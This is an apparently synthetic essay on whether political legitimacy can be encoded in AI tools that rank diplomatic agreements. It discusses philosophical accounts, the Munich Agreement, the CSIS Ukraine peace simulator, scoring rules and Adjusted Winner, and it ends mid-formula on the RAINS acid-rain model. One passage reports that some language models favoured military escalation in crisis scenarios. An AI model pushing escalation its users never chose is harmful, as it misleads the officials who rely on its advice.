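# Political legitimacy as an objective for AI in diplomacy: what can be formalised, and what is lost when it cannot

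## What an objective function is and what political legitimacy means

Political legitimacy is the standing that gives a government, an institution or a decision the right to bind people, as opposed to the mere power to make them comply. Philosophers have argued for centuries about where that standing comes from. Diplomats have begun to use artificial intelligence to prepare negotiations by summarising documents and drafting clauses, and some experimental systems also rank possible agreements. Any program that ranks agreements needs a rule for what makes one better than another. An obvious rule measures how far each side gets what it wants. Whether such a rule can also account for an agreement's legitimacy is an open question, partly technical and partly philosophical.

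Suppose two states dispute a river valley and their negotiators are considering two draft treaties. A program scores each draft from 0 to 100 on how far it meets each state's aims, then averages the two scores. Draft One gets 90 and 70, an average of 80, so it ranks above Draft Two, which gets 70 and 74, an average of 72. One of the negotiators then points out that Draft One moves the border and takes effect when signed by an interim president whose mandate ran out in the spring. Nobody has asked the forty thousand people in the valley who would change nationality. Draft Two leaves the border alone and takes effect only once both parliaments approve it. She asks whether Draft One would have the right to bind anyone, which the averages don't measure.

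### Objectives, constraints and proxies

An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which a system then tries to make as large as possible. A constraint is a condition that an outcome must meet to be considered at all, however well it scores. For the river valley, a designer could write one of each:

> maximise U(x) = ½ u₁(x) + ½ u₂(x)
>
> subject to: x takes effect only after both parliaments ratify it

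Here x is a draft, and u₁ and u₂ are the satisfaction scores of the two states. The constraint excludes Draft One, so Draft Two wins with 72.

The designer could instead have added a bonus for ratification to the objective. With a bonus of 5 points, Draft Two rises to 77 and still loses to the draft with 80. With 10, it wins with 82. Anything included in the objective can be traded off against the rest, so somebody has to decide how many points of satisfaction a parliament's ratification is worth. No number of points can make up for breaking a constraint, which makes constraints attractive, but also dangerous if the designer picks the wrong one.

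A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. The satisfaction scores are proxies, since an analyst has to infer a state's interests from position papers and speeches. For legitimacy, a designer might use the share of valley residents who tell a pollster they would accept the treaty. A month of one-sided broadcasting could raise that share by twenty points without changing who had the right to sign.

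All of this is decision support, meaning software that informs or ranks options for a person who makes the decision. The objective function can still matter when the negotiator is able to overrule the program, because it can determine which options she sees. It matters little when there are only two drafts and she can read both. But if the program generates ten thousand drafts and shows her only the five that score highest, the objective has excluded the rest before she can consider them.

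### What foreign ministries use

In 2026, foreign ministries use AI mostly for drafting and retrieval. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), Singapore's foreign minister described an assistant he assembled from existing tools and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It keeps his speeches and transcripts in a searchable memory and helps him with briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. The US State Department has a chatbot, StateChat, and a central repository of AI resources, AI.State, according to ExecutiveGov's *State Department Releases 2026 AI Strategy to Equip Diplomats With New Tools*. Mint reports that the department also uses AI to translate and summarise documents. Tools that compare outcomes are at an earlier stage. WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR report from 2025,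 mentions British work on planning negotiation scenarios and a Washington think tank's simulator for a Ukraine agreement. Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special representative, described a use between these two at a Moscow conference in November 2026. In remarks that 72news.ru (2026) carried from the agency TASS, he said a negotiator can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement would look like and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more. According to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, he also said that people must verify the results every time, and he did not say whether he had used AI in negotiations himself. UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) presented the same remarks as an admission that he had, which is more than he said.

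Dmitriev's example moves from drafting to ranking within two sentences. Asking for a text is drafting, but asking for one that serves Russia better requires a measure of "better", which here is the satisfaction of one state. This is proper, since an envoy's job is to push his side's case, but it shows how easily people can use an objective function without writing one down.

A model can also contain a standard even if nobody gave it an objective. Researchers at the Futures Lab of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank behind the Ukraine simulator, put tens of thousands of questions about crises and deterrence to eight models. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of the scenarios, WBGO reported, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation far more often, up to 45% of the time. The advice also varied with the country the imaginary diplomat served.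 Those models are several generations old now, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the concern behind them is still relevant. A diplomat who asked one of those models which draft was better would have received an answer with a leaning that no ministry had chosen.

Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, expects that the temptation to let such systems make decisions will grow as they get better at simulating negotiations. Balakrishnan holds that someone in authority can delegate work but not accountability, the duty to answer for the result. In his 2025 address to the UN Security Council, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, he had put the concern more broadly, saying that for eighty years diplomacy and deterrence have depended on the assumption that the other side is a human intelligence "with a brain and a heart".

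### The right to rule and the belief in it

People who call a treaty legitimate may mean that it has the right to bind, or that the public thinks it does. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes these two senses. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and attaching costs or benefits so that others follow them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense, also called perceived legitimacy, if people widely believe that it has that right. The paper uses the World Trade Organization as an example. People who disagree about whether the WTO is legitimate are usually not disagreeing about what anybody believes, so an opinion poll would not settle the matter.

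The German sociologist Max Weber defined legitimacy by belief alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a regime was legitimate for Weber when its participants had a certain faith in it, based on tradition, devotion to a leader, or trust in its legality. He thought such faith produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does, so a social scientist who wants to explain why people obey needs to know about it, as does someone predicting whether a ceasefire will hold. However, under Weber's definition a population cannot be wrong about whether its rulers are legitimate.

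David Beetham, a British political theorist, objected that people's belief in the legitimacy of a power relationship doesn't make it legitimate; it is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". This distinction would change what a designer measures. Suppose the valley's residents think a border may move only after a referendum, and 70% of them accept Draft One because state television has falsely told them one took place. A surveyor following Weber would ask whether they regard the treaty as legitimate, and 70% would say yes. A surveyor following Beetham would ask what would make a border change legitimate, then check whether it had happened, and would find that there was no referendum. Tommie Shelby, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, observes that political institutions often lack legitimacy in the eyes of oppressed minorities, who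 rightly see the social order as unjust. A national approval figure can hide these minorities' views.

Buchanan and Keohane add a further condition to the normative sense of legitimacy, which is a problem for any program that works by reading treaties. If an institution is legitimate, the people under its rules have content-independent reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere when others do. A reason is content-independent if it doesn't depend on a favourable judgement of what the rule says. In their example, a club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow each one whether or not she finds it useful.

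An ordinary scoring function takes the content of a draft and returns a number. The right to bind depends heavily on things outside the draft, such as who agreed to it and with what mandate. Two treaties with identical wording could differ completely in legitimacy because a government signed one of them under threat of invasion. A designer can partly fix this by widening x so that each option includes its history as well as its text. Deciding which facts about the history count is harder, and philosophers disagree about it.

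Buchanan and Keohane have standing institutions in mind, and a treaty is not one. But extending their account to treaties is a small step, because many treaties set up a commission or a court, and even a treaty that only sets a border is meant to bind people not yet born. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the concept to all forms of governance, from a local municipality to an international agency.

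### Justice, legality, efficiency and stability

Four concepts related to legitimacy are easier to define, and designers may be tempted to use one of them in its place. Each diverges from legitimacy in some ordinary cases.

Legitimacy differs from justice. Two freely elected parliaments, well informed and under no pressure, could ratify a water treaty that leaves the poorer towns short of water every August. Such a treaty would be unjust. The towns would seem to have reason to campaign for a revision, but no right to blow up the dam. John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so unjust institutions can be legitimate, although just institutions always are. Philip Pettit denies that just institutions are always legitimate, because a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is illegitimate. On his view, an outside power that dictated a perfectly fair division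 of the water would be acting illegitimately.

This dispute matters for a program that measures justice accurately and treats a high score as the test of legitimacy. If Rawls is right, the program approves no illegitimate treaties but rejects some legitimate ones. If Pettit is right, it also approves some illegitimate ones. Some philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Buchanan, define legitimacy as a minimum of justice, which would make a low threshold more defensible than a high one. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish legitimacy from justice because people disagree too much about justice for it to serve as a shared test. They add that progress towards justice needs working institutions, so withholding support from every unjust one would be self-defeating.

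Legality fails in a different way. If a junta that seized power six months ago signs a fisheries treaty through the proper diplomatic channels, international law may well treat the state as bound. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "International Legal Pedigree View" for the idea that an institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it by consent according to the recognised procedures. They reject this view because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and lack legitimacy themselves, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate.

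An agreement is efficient when no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Two naval powers could divide a third country's offshore gas so that neither could gain except at the other's expense. The division would be efficient between the two of them, but it would give neither any right to the gas. Buchanan and Keohane argue more generally that legitimacy cannot reduce to self-interest, because one can always sensibly ask whether an institution that serves one's interests is legitimate. They allow an exception for pure coordination. Nobody disputes the authority of the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because people have no reason to care which side it is. Parts of some treaties are also pure coordination, and a tool can ignore legitimacy in those parts without losing anything.

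Stability is weak evidence of legitimacy, though it is the most tempting substitute because it can be recorded. Fear can also produce stability, at least for a while. A ceasefire line can hold for forty years simply because one army is ten times the size of the other. Buchanan and Keohane expect support based on moral reasons to last longer than support based on interest or fear, since interests shift and threats lose their credibility. If they are right, legitimacy contributes to stability.

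### Where the right to bind might come from

John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without his own consent. His test is historical, in that legitimacy depends on whether authority was transferred in the right way. A designer who followed Locke would build a register of who agreed to which text, when they agreed, and whether they still do. In his reading of Locke, Rawls separates the consent that founds an authority from the consent by which people later join it. The register for a treaty meant to last for decades would need to record both.

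David Hume's objection implies that the register would be nearly empty, because states almost always arose from violence and their subjects never had a real chance to agree. Immanuel Kant accepted the point and turned the contract into a thought experiment, in which a law passes if everyone could have consented to it. This change matters greatly for software, because hypothetical consent is closer to a prediction than to a recorded fact, and language models are built to predict. A model could estimate that 83% of the valley would agree to Draft One under fair conditions. John Simmons, a present-day follower of Locke, argues that theorists of hypothetical consent confuse showing that an arrangement is good with showing that it has authority over particular people. He holds that only actual consent (free and informed, on most accounts) can establish that authority. On his view, the 83% is evidence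 about the draft's quality but does not bind anyone.

*Democratic procedure.* Pure proceduralists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that a decision is legitimate because it came out of a suitable democratic process, whatever the decision was. A designer who took this view would measure who had a vote, whether each vote counted equally, how long the debate lasted and who could speak in it, but would not score the treaty's content. David Estlund objected that tossing a coin is also a fair process, so fairness alone cannot explain what is special about democracy. Thomas Christiano answers that only democracy publicly treats people as equals.

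Other democrats value voting because it tends to produce correct decisions. Their best-known argument is the Condorcet jury theorem. It applies when there are two options, one of them correct, and voters judge independently and are each right more often than wrong. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and this probability rises with the number of voters. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. With 101 such voters, the probability is about 0.98.

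This is an uncomfortable argument for a democrat to rely on here. If votes confer legitimacy because they track the correct answer, then a program that was right with probability 0.99 would have a better claim to legitimacy, and parliaments would be unnecessary. Cristina Lafont's criticism of epistemic theories of democracy applies to this case, although she does not discuss software. Such theories imply that citizens ought to defer once someone has identified the correct decision. She argues that democracy's legitimacy comes from treating each citizen as someone to whom others owe a justification, which they would not owe to a mere supplier of information.

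Rawls's "liberal principle of legitimacy" is a standard of public justification. It holds that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable and rational citizens could accept, on the basis of reasoning they all share. A designer would have to test whether each provision that coerces someone can be justified by a reason that every reasonable person could accept. The difficulty is deciding who counts as reasonable. Because people disagree deeply about morality and religion, a strict definition excludes many of them, while a broad one leaves very few provisions that pass the test.

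Gerald Gaus and others offer a version that suits diplomacy better, in which reasonable people need only agree on the decision and may have different reasons for it. Governments often sign treaties this way, one for trade and the other for security. A tool could plausibly check whether each side has a sufficient reason by its own standards, but that comes close to checking satisfaction again. Rawls meant the principle for constitutional matters inside a democracy. He based relations between peoples on the consent of "well-ordered" peoples, which need not be democratic.

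*Service to those governed.* Joseph Raz defends what he calls the normal justification thesis. Authority is legitimate over a person if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting its directives as binding than by acting on her own judgement. Suppose R measures how well someone complies with those reasons. Then Raz's condition has roughly this form:

> E[R, if she follows the authority] > E[R, if she follows her own judgement]

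A fisheries commission is one example. Every fleet has reason to preserve the fish stock, but each does this badly alone, and all do better by accepting the commission's quotas. This account looks like something a computer could evaluate, because it compares two expected values. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian view, on which a law's legitimacy depends on its contribution to the citizens' happiness, is even easier to express as an objective function.

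We should be somewhat suspicious that these accounts fit an objective function so easily. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that the utilitarian account will convince only those who gain from the calculation and offers nothing to those who lose. Raz's version is incomplete because somebody must first specify which reasons apply to the fishermen and how much each weighs. Fabienne Peter does not oppose this approach, since she argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, but she holds that the evidence often fails to single out one right political decision. In those cases, an authority cannot earn legitimacy by knowing the right decision.

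*Input, throughput and output.* Political scientists who study the European Union often use a scheme that cuts across these theories. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between works, is open and inclusive, and has officials who answer for it. This list is the most convenient for a designer because each heading suggests indicators, such as turnout for input, published minutes for throughput and changes in income for output.

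Schmidt also claimed that good results (output) can make up for thin participation (input), and strong participation for poor results, but that throughput does not trade off in this way. A clean process cannot make a bad policy that nobody voted for legitimate, but a corrupt process can undermine the legitimacy of both participation and results. This counts against simply adding up the columns, because in an objective function input and output would behave like terms in a sum, and throughput more like a constraint.

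### Three audiences for one agreement

A domestic law has one public and, in a settled democracy, one recognised procedure for making it, but the legitimacy of a diplomatic agreement depends on several audiences at once, and no procedure covers them all. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such a procedure will appear soon, because the world's people do not see themselves as a single political community and have no structure through which to exercise democratic control.

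States are one audience. The state-centred view of international legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with a people-centred one, treats international society as domestic society on a larger scale, with states in the place of persons. An agreement therefore needs the consent of the states it binds. The best argument for requiring consent is that it stops strong states from doing as they like with weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that it also gives tyrannies a veto. They add that even among democracies consent is often hardly voluntary, because weak states lose so much by staying out of a body such as the WTO.

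Each delegation also has an audience at home, the citizens it speaks for. Voters delegate authority to parliament, parliament to a ministry, and the ministry to its envoys. Buchanan and Keohane worry that the popular will weakens at every link in this chain, until it has only nominal influence on how officials use their power. A ranking tool adds another link, the analyst who set the weights, over whom voters have even less influence than they have over the ambassador.

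An agreement also affects people who have no seat anywhere. Buchanan and Keohane mention individuals on the blacklists of the Security Council's Sanctions Committee and those who suffer from trade rules on essential medicines. Democracy at home does not help them much, since democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. Technology can help some of these people be heard. In Libya in 2020, the United Nations used a platform called Remesh to collect the views of thousands of citizens during the peace process, as Mint recounts, but someone had to decide whom to include. Sofia Näsström raises this problem in political theory, where the question of what makes the constitution of the people legitimate comes before the question of whether a government is legitimate. In the river valley, the electorate could be the forty thousand residents or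 the forty million citizens of the state that now holds the valley. Neither electorate can authorise itself, and the choice between them may settle the result, since their votes could easily go opposite ways.

Buchanan and Keohane's proposal addresses all three audiences. They hold a strong presumption that a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, whoever the victims are. It should provide at least as much benefit as any obvious feasible alternative and follow its own rules and procedures. Read as a specification, most of these requirements are constraints, and only the comparison of benefits resembles a ranking.

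### Munich, 1938

On 30 September 1938, Germany, Italy, Britain and France signed an agreement in Munich that transferred the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, to Germany. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the conference. Its government accepted the terms the same day, under threat of invasion and with no prospect of help from its French ally.

A score measuring how satisfied the four signatories were with the 1938 Munich Agreement would have been high. Negotiators compare a deal with its no-deal value, which is what a party expects if the talks fail. Germany gained the Sudetenland without a war, Britain and France avoided a war they did not feel ready to fight, and Mussolini took credit as the broker. Several proxies for legitimacy would also have been favourable. Crowds cheered Neville Chamberlain in London and Édouard Daladier in Paris, and on 6 October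 the House of Commons endorsed the government's policy by 366 votes to 144.

Adding Czechoslovakia to the sum as a fifth party may not fix the problem. Once Britain and France had made clear that they would not fight, Czechoslovakia's no-deal value was that of a war against Germany alone, and losing the borderlands may well have scored higher. The threat that made the agreement illegitimate would then also make it look acceptable to Czechoslovakia, because it lowered the value of refusing.

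Stefan Heumann, who directs a Berlin think tank on digital policy, told NPR in a report carried by WBGO that contemporaries saw appeasement at Munich as de-escalation, but it led to catastrophe. He argued that labels such as "escalate" and "de-escalate" are therefore too simple for an AI system to rely on. His objection is about consequences, and a better forecast would answer it. German troops entered Prague in March 1939, so an objective function with a one-year horizon and a good model of Hitler would have given the agreement a low score. If Hitler had instead stopped at the new border and the peace had lasted fifty years, the agreement would have scored very well over the long term, but the Czechoslovak grievance would have been the same as in 1938.

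A constraint works better. If no territory may be transferred without the free consent of the state that holds it, the Munich agreement is excluded however highly it scores. Munich also shows the protective argument for state consent at its strongest. Buchanan and Keohane's objection to a universal veto loses much of its force here, because it concerns standing institutions, in which weak states hold a numerical majority. They grant that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions, and at Munich four powers acted outside any institution at the expense of a democracy.

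The same constraint protects the other audiences less. Czechoslovakia's 1920 constitution allowed borders to be changed only by constitutional law, and parliament never passed one for the Sudetenland. Under a rule that requires only a state's consent, the government's agreement has to count as that consent, even without such a law. Most of the region's German speakers had voted that spring for the party allied with Hitler, and many welcomed the transfer. The Czechs, Jews and German Social Democrats who lived among them had no say, and many fled. The agreement provided for plebiscites in some districts, but none was held. These people would have had no more say if a government in Prague had signed away the same land under no threat.

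## Scoring an agreement by how well it satisfies the parties

The Munich Agreement of 1938 would have scored well on the parties' satisfaction because the four powers that signed it got what they wanted. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has built software that scores draft agreements this way, to help people think through a settlement to the ongoing war between Russia and Ukraine. Anyone can try it in a browser. The lab has explained its method, so readers can follow a provision from the experts' questionnaire to the final chart and see where the method leaves out questions of legitimacy.

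### The CSIS simulator

CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes how researchers gathered peace plans published since January 2024, including Ukraine's Peace Formula and proposals from experts and third countries, and used AI to help reduce them to the 20 provisions a draft may contain. The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* lists four on territory, seven on security, six on economics and three on justice and accountability. Some are opposites. Under item 5, Ukraine gives up its ambition to join NATO, while under item 6 it becomes a member. Item 14 returns Russia's frozen assets, while item 15 puts them towards rebuilding Ukraine.

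CSIS then invited policy specialists and people close to the negotiations to score the provisions on behalf of four stakeholders: Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe (the EU and Britain together). They gave each provision two scores from 0 to 10 for each stakeholder. The satisfaction score measures how far the provision meets the stakeholder's core interests, and the negotiability score measures how willing the stakeholder is to compromise on it. For twenty provisions, this makes 160 scores, and the tool calculates everything else from them by arithmetic.

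Experts disagree, and some mark harder than others. CSIS pools their answers with a Bayesian item response model. Item response models come from educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a survey of experts, such a model separates the position that they are all trying to estimate from each expert's marking habits. In its simplest form:

> rating = stakeholder's actual position + expert's tendency to mark high or low + random error

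If one expert scores a provision 3 when the others score it 5, and also scores everything else about two points lower than they do, the model attributes the gap to that expert's severity and corrects for it. "Bayesian" means the estimate is a range of more and less probable values, which narrows as answers accumulate. But the model can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. If they all infer what Ukraine wants from its government's statements, the pooled score will be a precise estimate of what the government wants.

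A user builds a treaty by dragging provisions into a draft. Icons show which stakeholders would support, oppose or negotiate over each provision. A radar chart shows each stakeholder's overall satisfaction and negotiability, with a line marking the minimum it would accept. CSIS calculated this line from the stakeholder's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), so it represents the value of no deal to that party. CSIS expects a stakeholder below the line to abandon the talks. If the draft leaves someone below it, the user can press "Optimize Draft", and the tool highlights the provisions most likely to improve the draft. The user then decides whether to swap them in.

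CSIS explains the aim of this step in words. A fair transcription into symbols would be:

> maximise N(x)
>
> subject to: Sᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe

Here x is the set of provisions in the draft, N is the parties' combined negotiability, Sᵢ is the satisfaction of stakeholder i, and tᵢ is the minimum that Sᵢ must reach. Negotiability is the objective, and satisfaction is mainly a constraint. Twenty provisions allow over a million combinations, so the experts could only score provisions one at a time, and a draft's score has to be derived from those separate scores. This is a weakness because the significance of a limit on the size of Ukraine's army depends on whether foreign troops guarantee the border.

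Benjamin Jensen, the lab's director, described the tool differently to NPR. In a report carried by the radio station Michigan Public in May 2025, he said the researchers started by training an AI model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's stance. That sounds more like a separate CSIS study from February 2025, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, which used 333 peace agreements and 79 articles. Even that study did not train a model on the treaties, but used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and supplies them to an existing language model. The difference affects how much authority a user should give the scores. Under the published method, the scores reflect the judgement of the experts who answered a survey, and the historical record of what made treaties last enters only through what those experts know.

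### Whom and what the scores count

Ukraine has a single satisfaction score, which covers its president, its parliament, a soldier at the front and a family in occupied Melitopol. Europe also has a single score, which covers both Poland and Hungary. The residents of the occupied territories are not separate stakeholders, although three of the four territorial provisions concern which state will rule them. The refugees and the deported children whom item 19 would bring home are not separate stakeholders either. The United States is scored on the same scale as Ukraine, so an American interest in item 17, which gives Western companies the use of Ukrainian resources, can offset a Ukrainian interest in Ukrainian land.

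None of the 20 provisions concerns how the agreement would get its authority. A user cannot add a vote in the Ukrainian parliament, or the nationwide referendum that Article 73 of Ukraine's constitution requires for any change to the country's territory. The closest provision is item 20, elections in Ukraine before a settlement, which the simulator scores like any other demand. In November 2025 the lab applied its survey to Donald Trump's peace plan, which called for elections within 100 days. CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* reports low satisfaction with early elections and only middling negotiability, and concludes that they would be more likely to destabilise the settlement than to legitimise it. That may well be right, since a wartime election could go wrong in many ways, but the survey measured what the stakeholders want, and a stakeholder might dislike an election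 because it would give somebody a new mandate.

Accountability for Russian war crimes, including trials, is item 18 of the simulator's twenty. A user can put it in the draft, leave it out, or exchange it for gas transit if that improves the chart. The victims have no score of their own, so the value of a trial depends entirely on how much the four stakeholders want one. The United Nations instead places a constraint on its mediators, who may not endorse an amnesty for war crimes or crimes against humanity.

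In the lab's commentaries on items like this, the analysts use the word "legitimacy" to explain their results, but they have no score for it. In October 2025, CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* called full Russian withdrawal with comprehensive accountability "morally compelling but strategically improbable". A month later, Trump's plan offered a full amnesty to all parties. Experts scored this among the options most satisfying to Russia and least satisfying to Ukraine. When the lab reran the survey with a language model as the judge, the model also strongly favoured trials. CSIS adds that a blanket amnesty undermines the legitimacy of any settlement.

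The negotiability score also rewards stubbornness. In a CSIS illustration, Russia has high satisfaction and low negotiability, which suggests a hard line, while Ukraine has moderate satisfaction and higher negotiability, which suggests room for compromise. A user who follows the chart will seek concessions from Ukraine, because they are easier to get there. Human mediators also look for the easiest concessions, but a government that knew how the tool worked would have a reason to appear less flexible than it is.

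If the simulator only forecasts what the parties would accept, there is good reason to leave justice out of the 160 numbers, because extra marks for justice would make the forecasts worse. The lab's programme on AI and conflict does aim to give mediators more options while leaving the judgement to them, according to CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict*. This defence is weaker for the button, because a tool that recommends changes needs some reason to call them improvements, and the lab's reason is that the agreement should last. The lab's February 2025 study cites research that links durable agreements to the participation of civil society groups, such as religious and human rights organisations, and in some cases to trials, truth commissions or reparations. The simulator has no score for civil society, so its list of stakeholders looks too short even for the lab's own aim.

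### Three rules for combining the scores

The simulator shows four satisfaction scores side by side and leaves the user to compare them. A program that ranks drafts has to turn the four scores into one, and there are several respectable ways to do this. Let uᵢ(x) be the satisfaction of party i with draft x, and dᵢ its no-deal value. Then for n parties:

> Sum: W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)
>
> Nash product: W(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)
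>
> Worst-off: W(x) = the smallest of u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)

The Nash product, from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies the parties' gains over having no deal. It applies only to drafts that leave every party better off than no deal would.

Suppose that four parties have three drafts in front of them, and that each party would walk away from anything below 4.

| Draft | Scores of the four parties | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off |
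|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 7, 5 | **26** | 5 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 15 | 5 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 | **6** |
| C | 7, 7, 6, 5 | 25 | 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = **18** | 5 |

Each rule selects a different draft. The rules all use the same scores, and every draft clears the threshold, so the difference comes entirely from their formulas.

A has a higher total than C because the first party gains two points and the third gains one, while the second loses two. Adding the scores assumes that a point is worth the same to every party, which is hard to defend when the points come from experts' impressions on a scale of 0 to 10. If we double the second party's scores because it has more at stake, C wins with 32, against 31 for A and 30 for B.

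The Nash product doesn't have this problem. If a designer doubles one party's scores and its no-deal value, all three products double and their order stays the same. The Nash product also penalises lopsided drafts, because a very small gain for one party lowers the whole product. But it is sensitive to the no-deal values, which analysts can only estimate. If the threshold rises from 4 to 5, the products of A and C fall to zero and B wins. The formula also ignores how a no-deal value came about, even though military force can lower one.

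The worst-off rule resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. It ignores everything except the lowest score, so draft B would rank above a draft that gave one party 5.9 and the other three 10 each. It also gives each party a reason to understate its satisfaction. CSIS's guidance slightly favours this rule, since it recommends the "Optimize Draft" button to users who need to raise the satisfaction of the lowest-scoring parties.

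Efficiency cannot settle the choice, because moving from any of these drafts to another makes at least one party worse off. A designer who chooses the sum has in effect decided that the second party should get 5 rather than 7 so that the first can have 9. Between states, a decision about who gets what is political. The designer may never have thought of it that way, especially if the sum was the software's default.

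The program could show negotiators all three rankings. That would be an improvement, because if the rankings differed, negotiators would see that the choice depends on a question of distribution and could argue about it openly. This works well for three drafts, but a program that searches a million combinations needs some rule to guide the search.

All three rules also treat the parties as interchangeable. If the first two parties in Draft A have equal no-deal values, swapping their scores leaves the draft's sum, product and minimum unchanged. The ranking is therefore the same whether the 9 belongs to a state that invaded its neighbour or to the neighbour. A designer could correct for this with weights, though someone would need the standing to choose them.

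### Adjusted Winner and Camp David

Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, devised a procedure in which the parties do the scoring themselves. It is called Adjusted Winner, and it works for two sides. Each side has 100 points to spread over the issues that divide them, according to how much it cares about each. Take two states, P and Q, that are in dispute over some land, a water supply and a toll road:

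| Issue | Points from P | Points from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 55 | 30 |
| Water | 20 | 30 |
| Toll road | 25 | 40 |

Each issue goes first to the side that gave it more points. P wins the land, worth 55 points to it, and Q wins the water and the road, worth 70. Because Q is ahead, it has to hand something back, starting with the issue on which the ratio of its points to P's is lowest. The ratio is 30/20 = 1.5 for water and 40/25 = 1.6 for the road, so Q gives up part of the water. If f is the share that it gives up, the totals are equal when:

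> 55 + 20f = 70 − 30f, so f = 0.3

P gets the land and 30% of the water, Q gets the rest, and each ends up with 61 of its own points.

Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, list three properties of the result. It is envy-free, because each side gets at least 50 of its points and so would not prefer the other's share. It is equitable, because both sides get the same number of points. It is efficient, because no other settlement is better for both. These are strong guarantees for a simple procedure. Because each side starts with 100 points, neither needs to make any further comparison between its points and the other's.

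A side that lies about its priorities will usually hurt itself by winning things it does not want. According to Pacific Standard, lying helps only a side that knows precisely how the other will distribute its points. In the example, if Q knew P's points, it could report 53 for the land, 21 for the water and 26 for the road. Q would then get all the water, all the road and about 7% of the land, a total worth 72 points under its true priorities. P would get 51. This condition is less reassuring in diplomacy than in a divorce, because intelligence services exist partly to find out what the other side wants.

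Brams and Togman used the 1978 Camp David agreement between Egypt and Israel to show how Adjusted Winner could have produced a settlement. Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin never distributed any points, so the analysts assigned them based on what each side seemed to want. This removes much of the procedure's appeal. In a live negotiation, a government that distributes its own points commits itself to a view of its priorities and may agree in advance to accept the outcome, which would be close to consent. In a retrospective exercise, the points are an outsider's estimate of satisfaction, as in the CSIS simulator.

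The procedure also covers only the two sides that hold points. To illustrate a tie, Pacific Standard supposes that Egypt and Israel each give 20 points to Palestinian rights, and Egypt wins the issue if its total is below Israel's. The Palestinians were not at Camp David and have no points in this example, so one of the two other parties wins the issue of their rights. The division could be free of envy between Egypt and Israel regardless of what the Palestinians thought of it.

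### The acid-rain talks and the 1994 Oslo Protocol

Diplomats once put an optimiser at the centre of a major negotiation, and they were satisfied enough to use it again. The model, RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), was developed during the 1980s by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that it was the first computer model to play a central part in an environmental agreement. IIASA is describing its own work, but independent accounts also give the model a large role.

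Sulphur dioxide from power stations drifts across borders and falls as acid rain, so one country's emissions can kill another country's lakes. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* recounts that European governments took a first step in 1985, when they agreed to cut emissions by 30% each without an integrated model of the problem. A uniform cut is easy to explain but wasteful, because the cost of removing a tonne of sulphur and the harm it does both vary from place to place.

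Altman, Amann and colleagues (1994), in *Cost-Effective Sulphur Emission Reduction Under Uncertainty*, describe the model that informed the second treaty. It covered 38 sources of sulphur: 26 countries, seven regions of the former Soviet Union, and five sea areas where ships were the polluters. It divided the land into 547 squares, each 150 kilometres on a side. For each source there was a cost curve, which started with the cheapest ways to reduce emissions and rose as those ran out. A table of coefficients, which meteorologists calculated from wind, rain and emissions data, gave the share of each source's sulphur that fell on each square. The optimisation was:

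> minimise f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₃₈(x₃₈)
>
> subject to: Tx ≤ b and l ≤ x ≤ u

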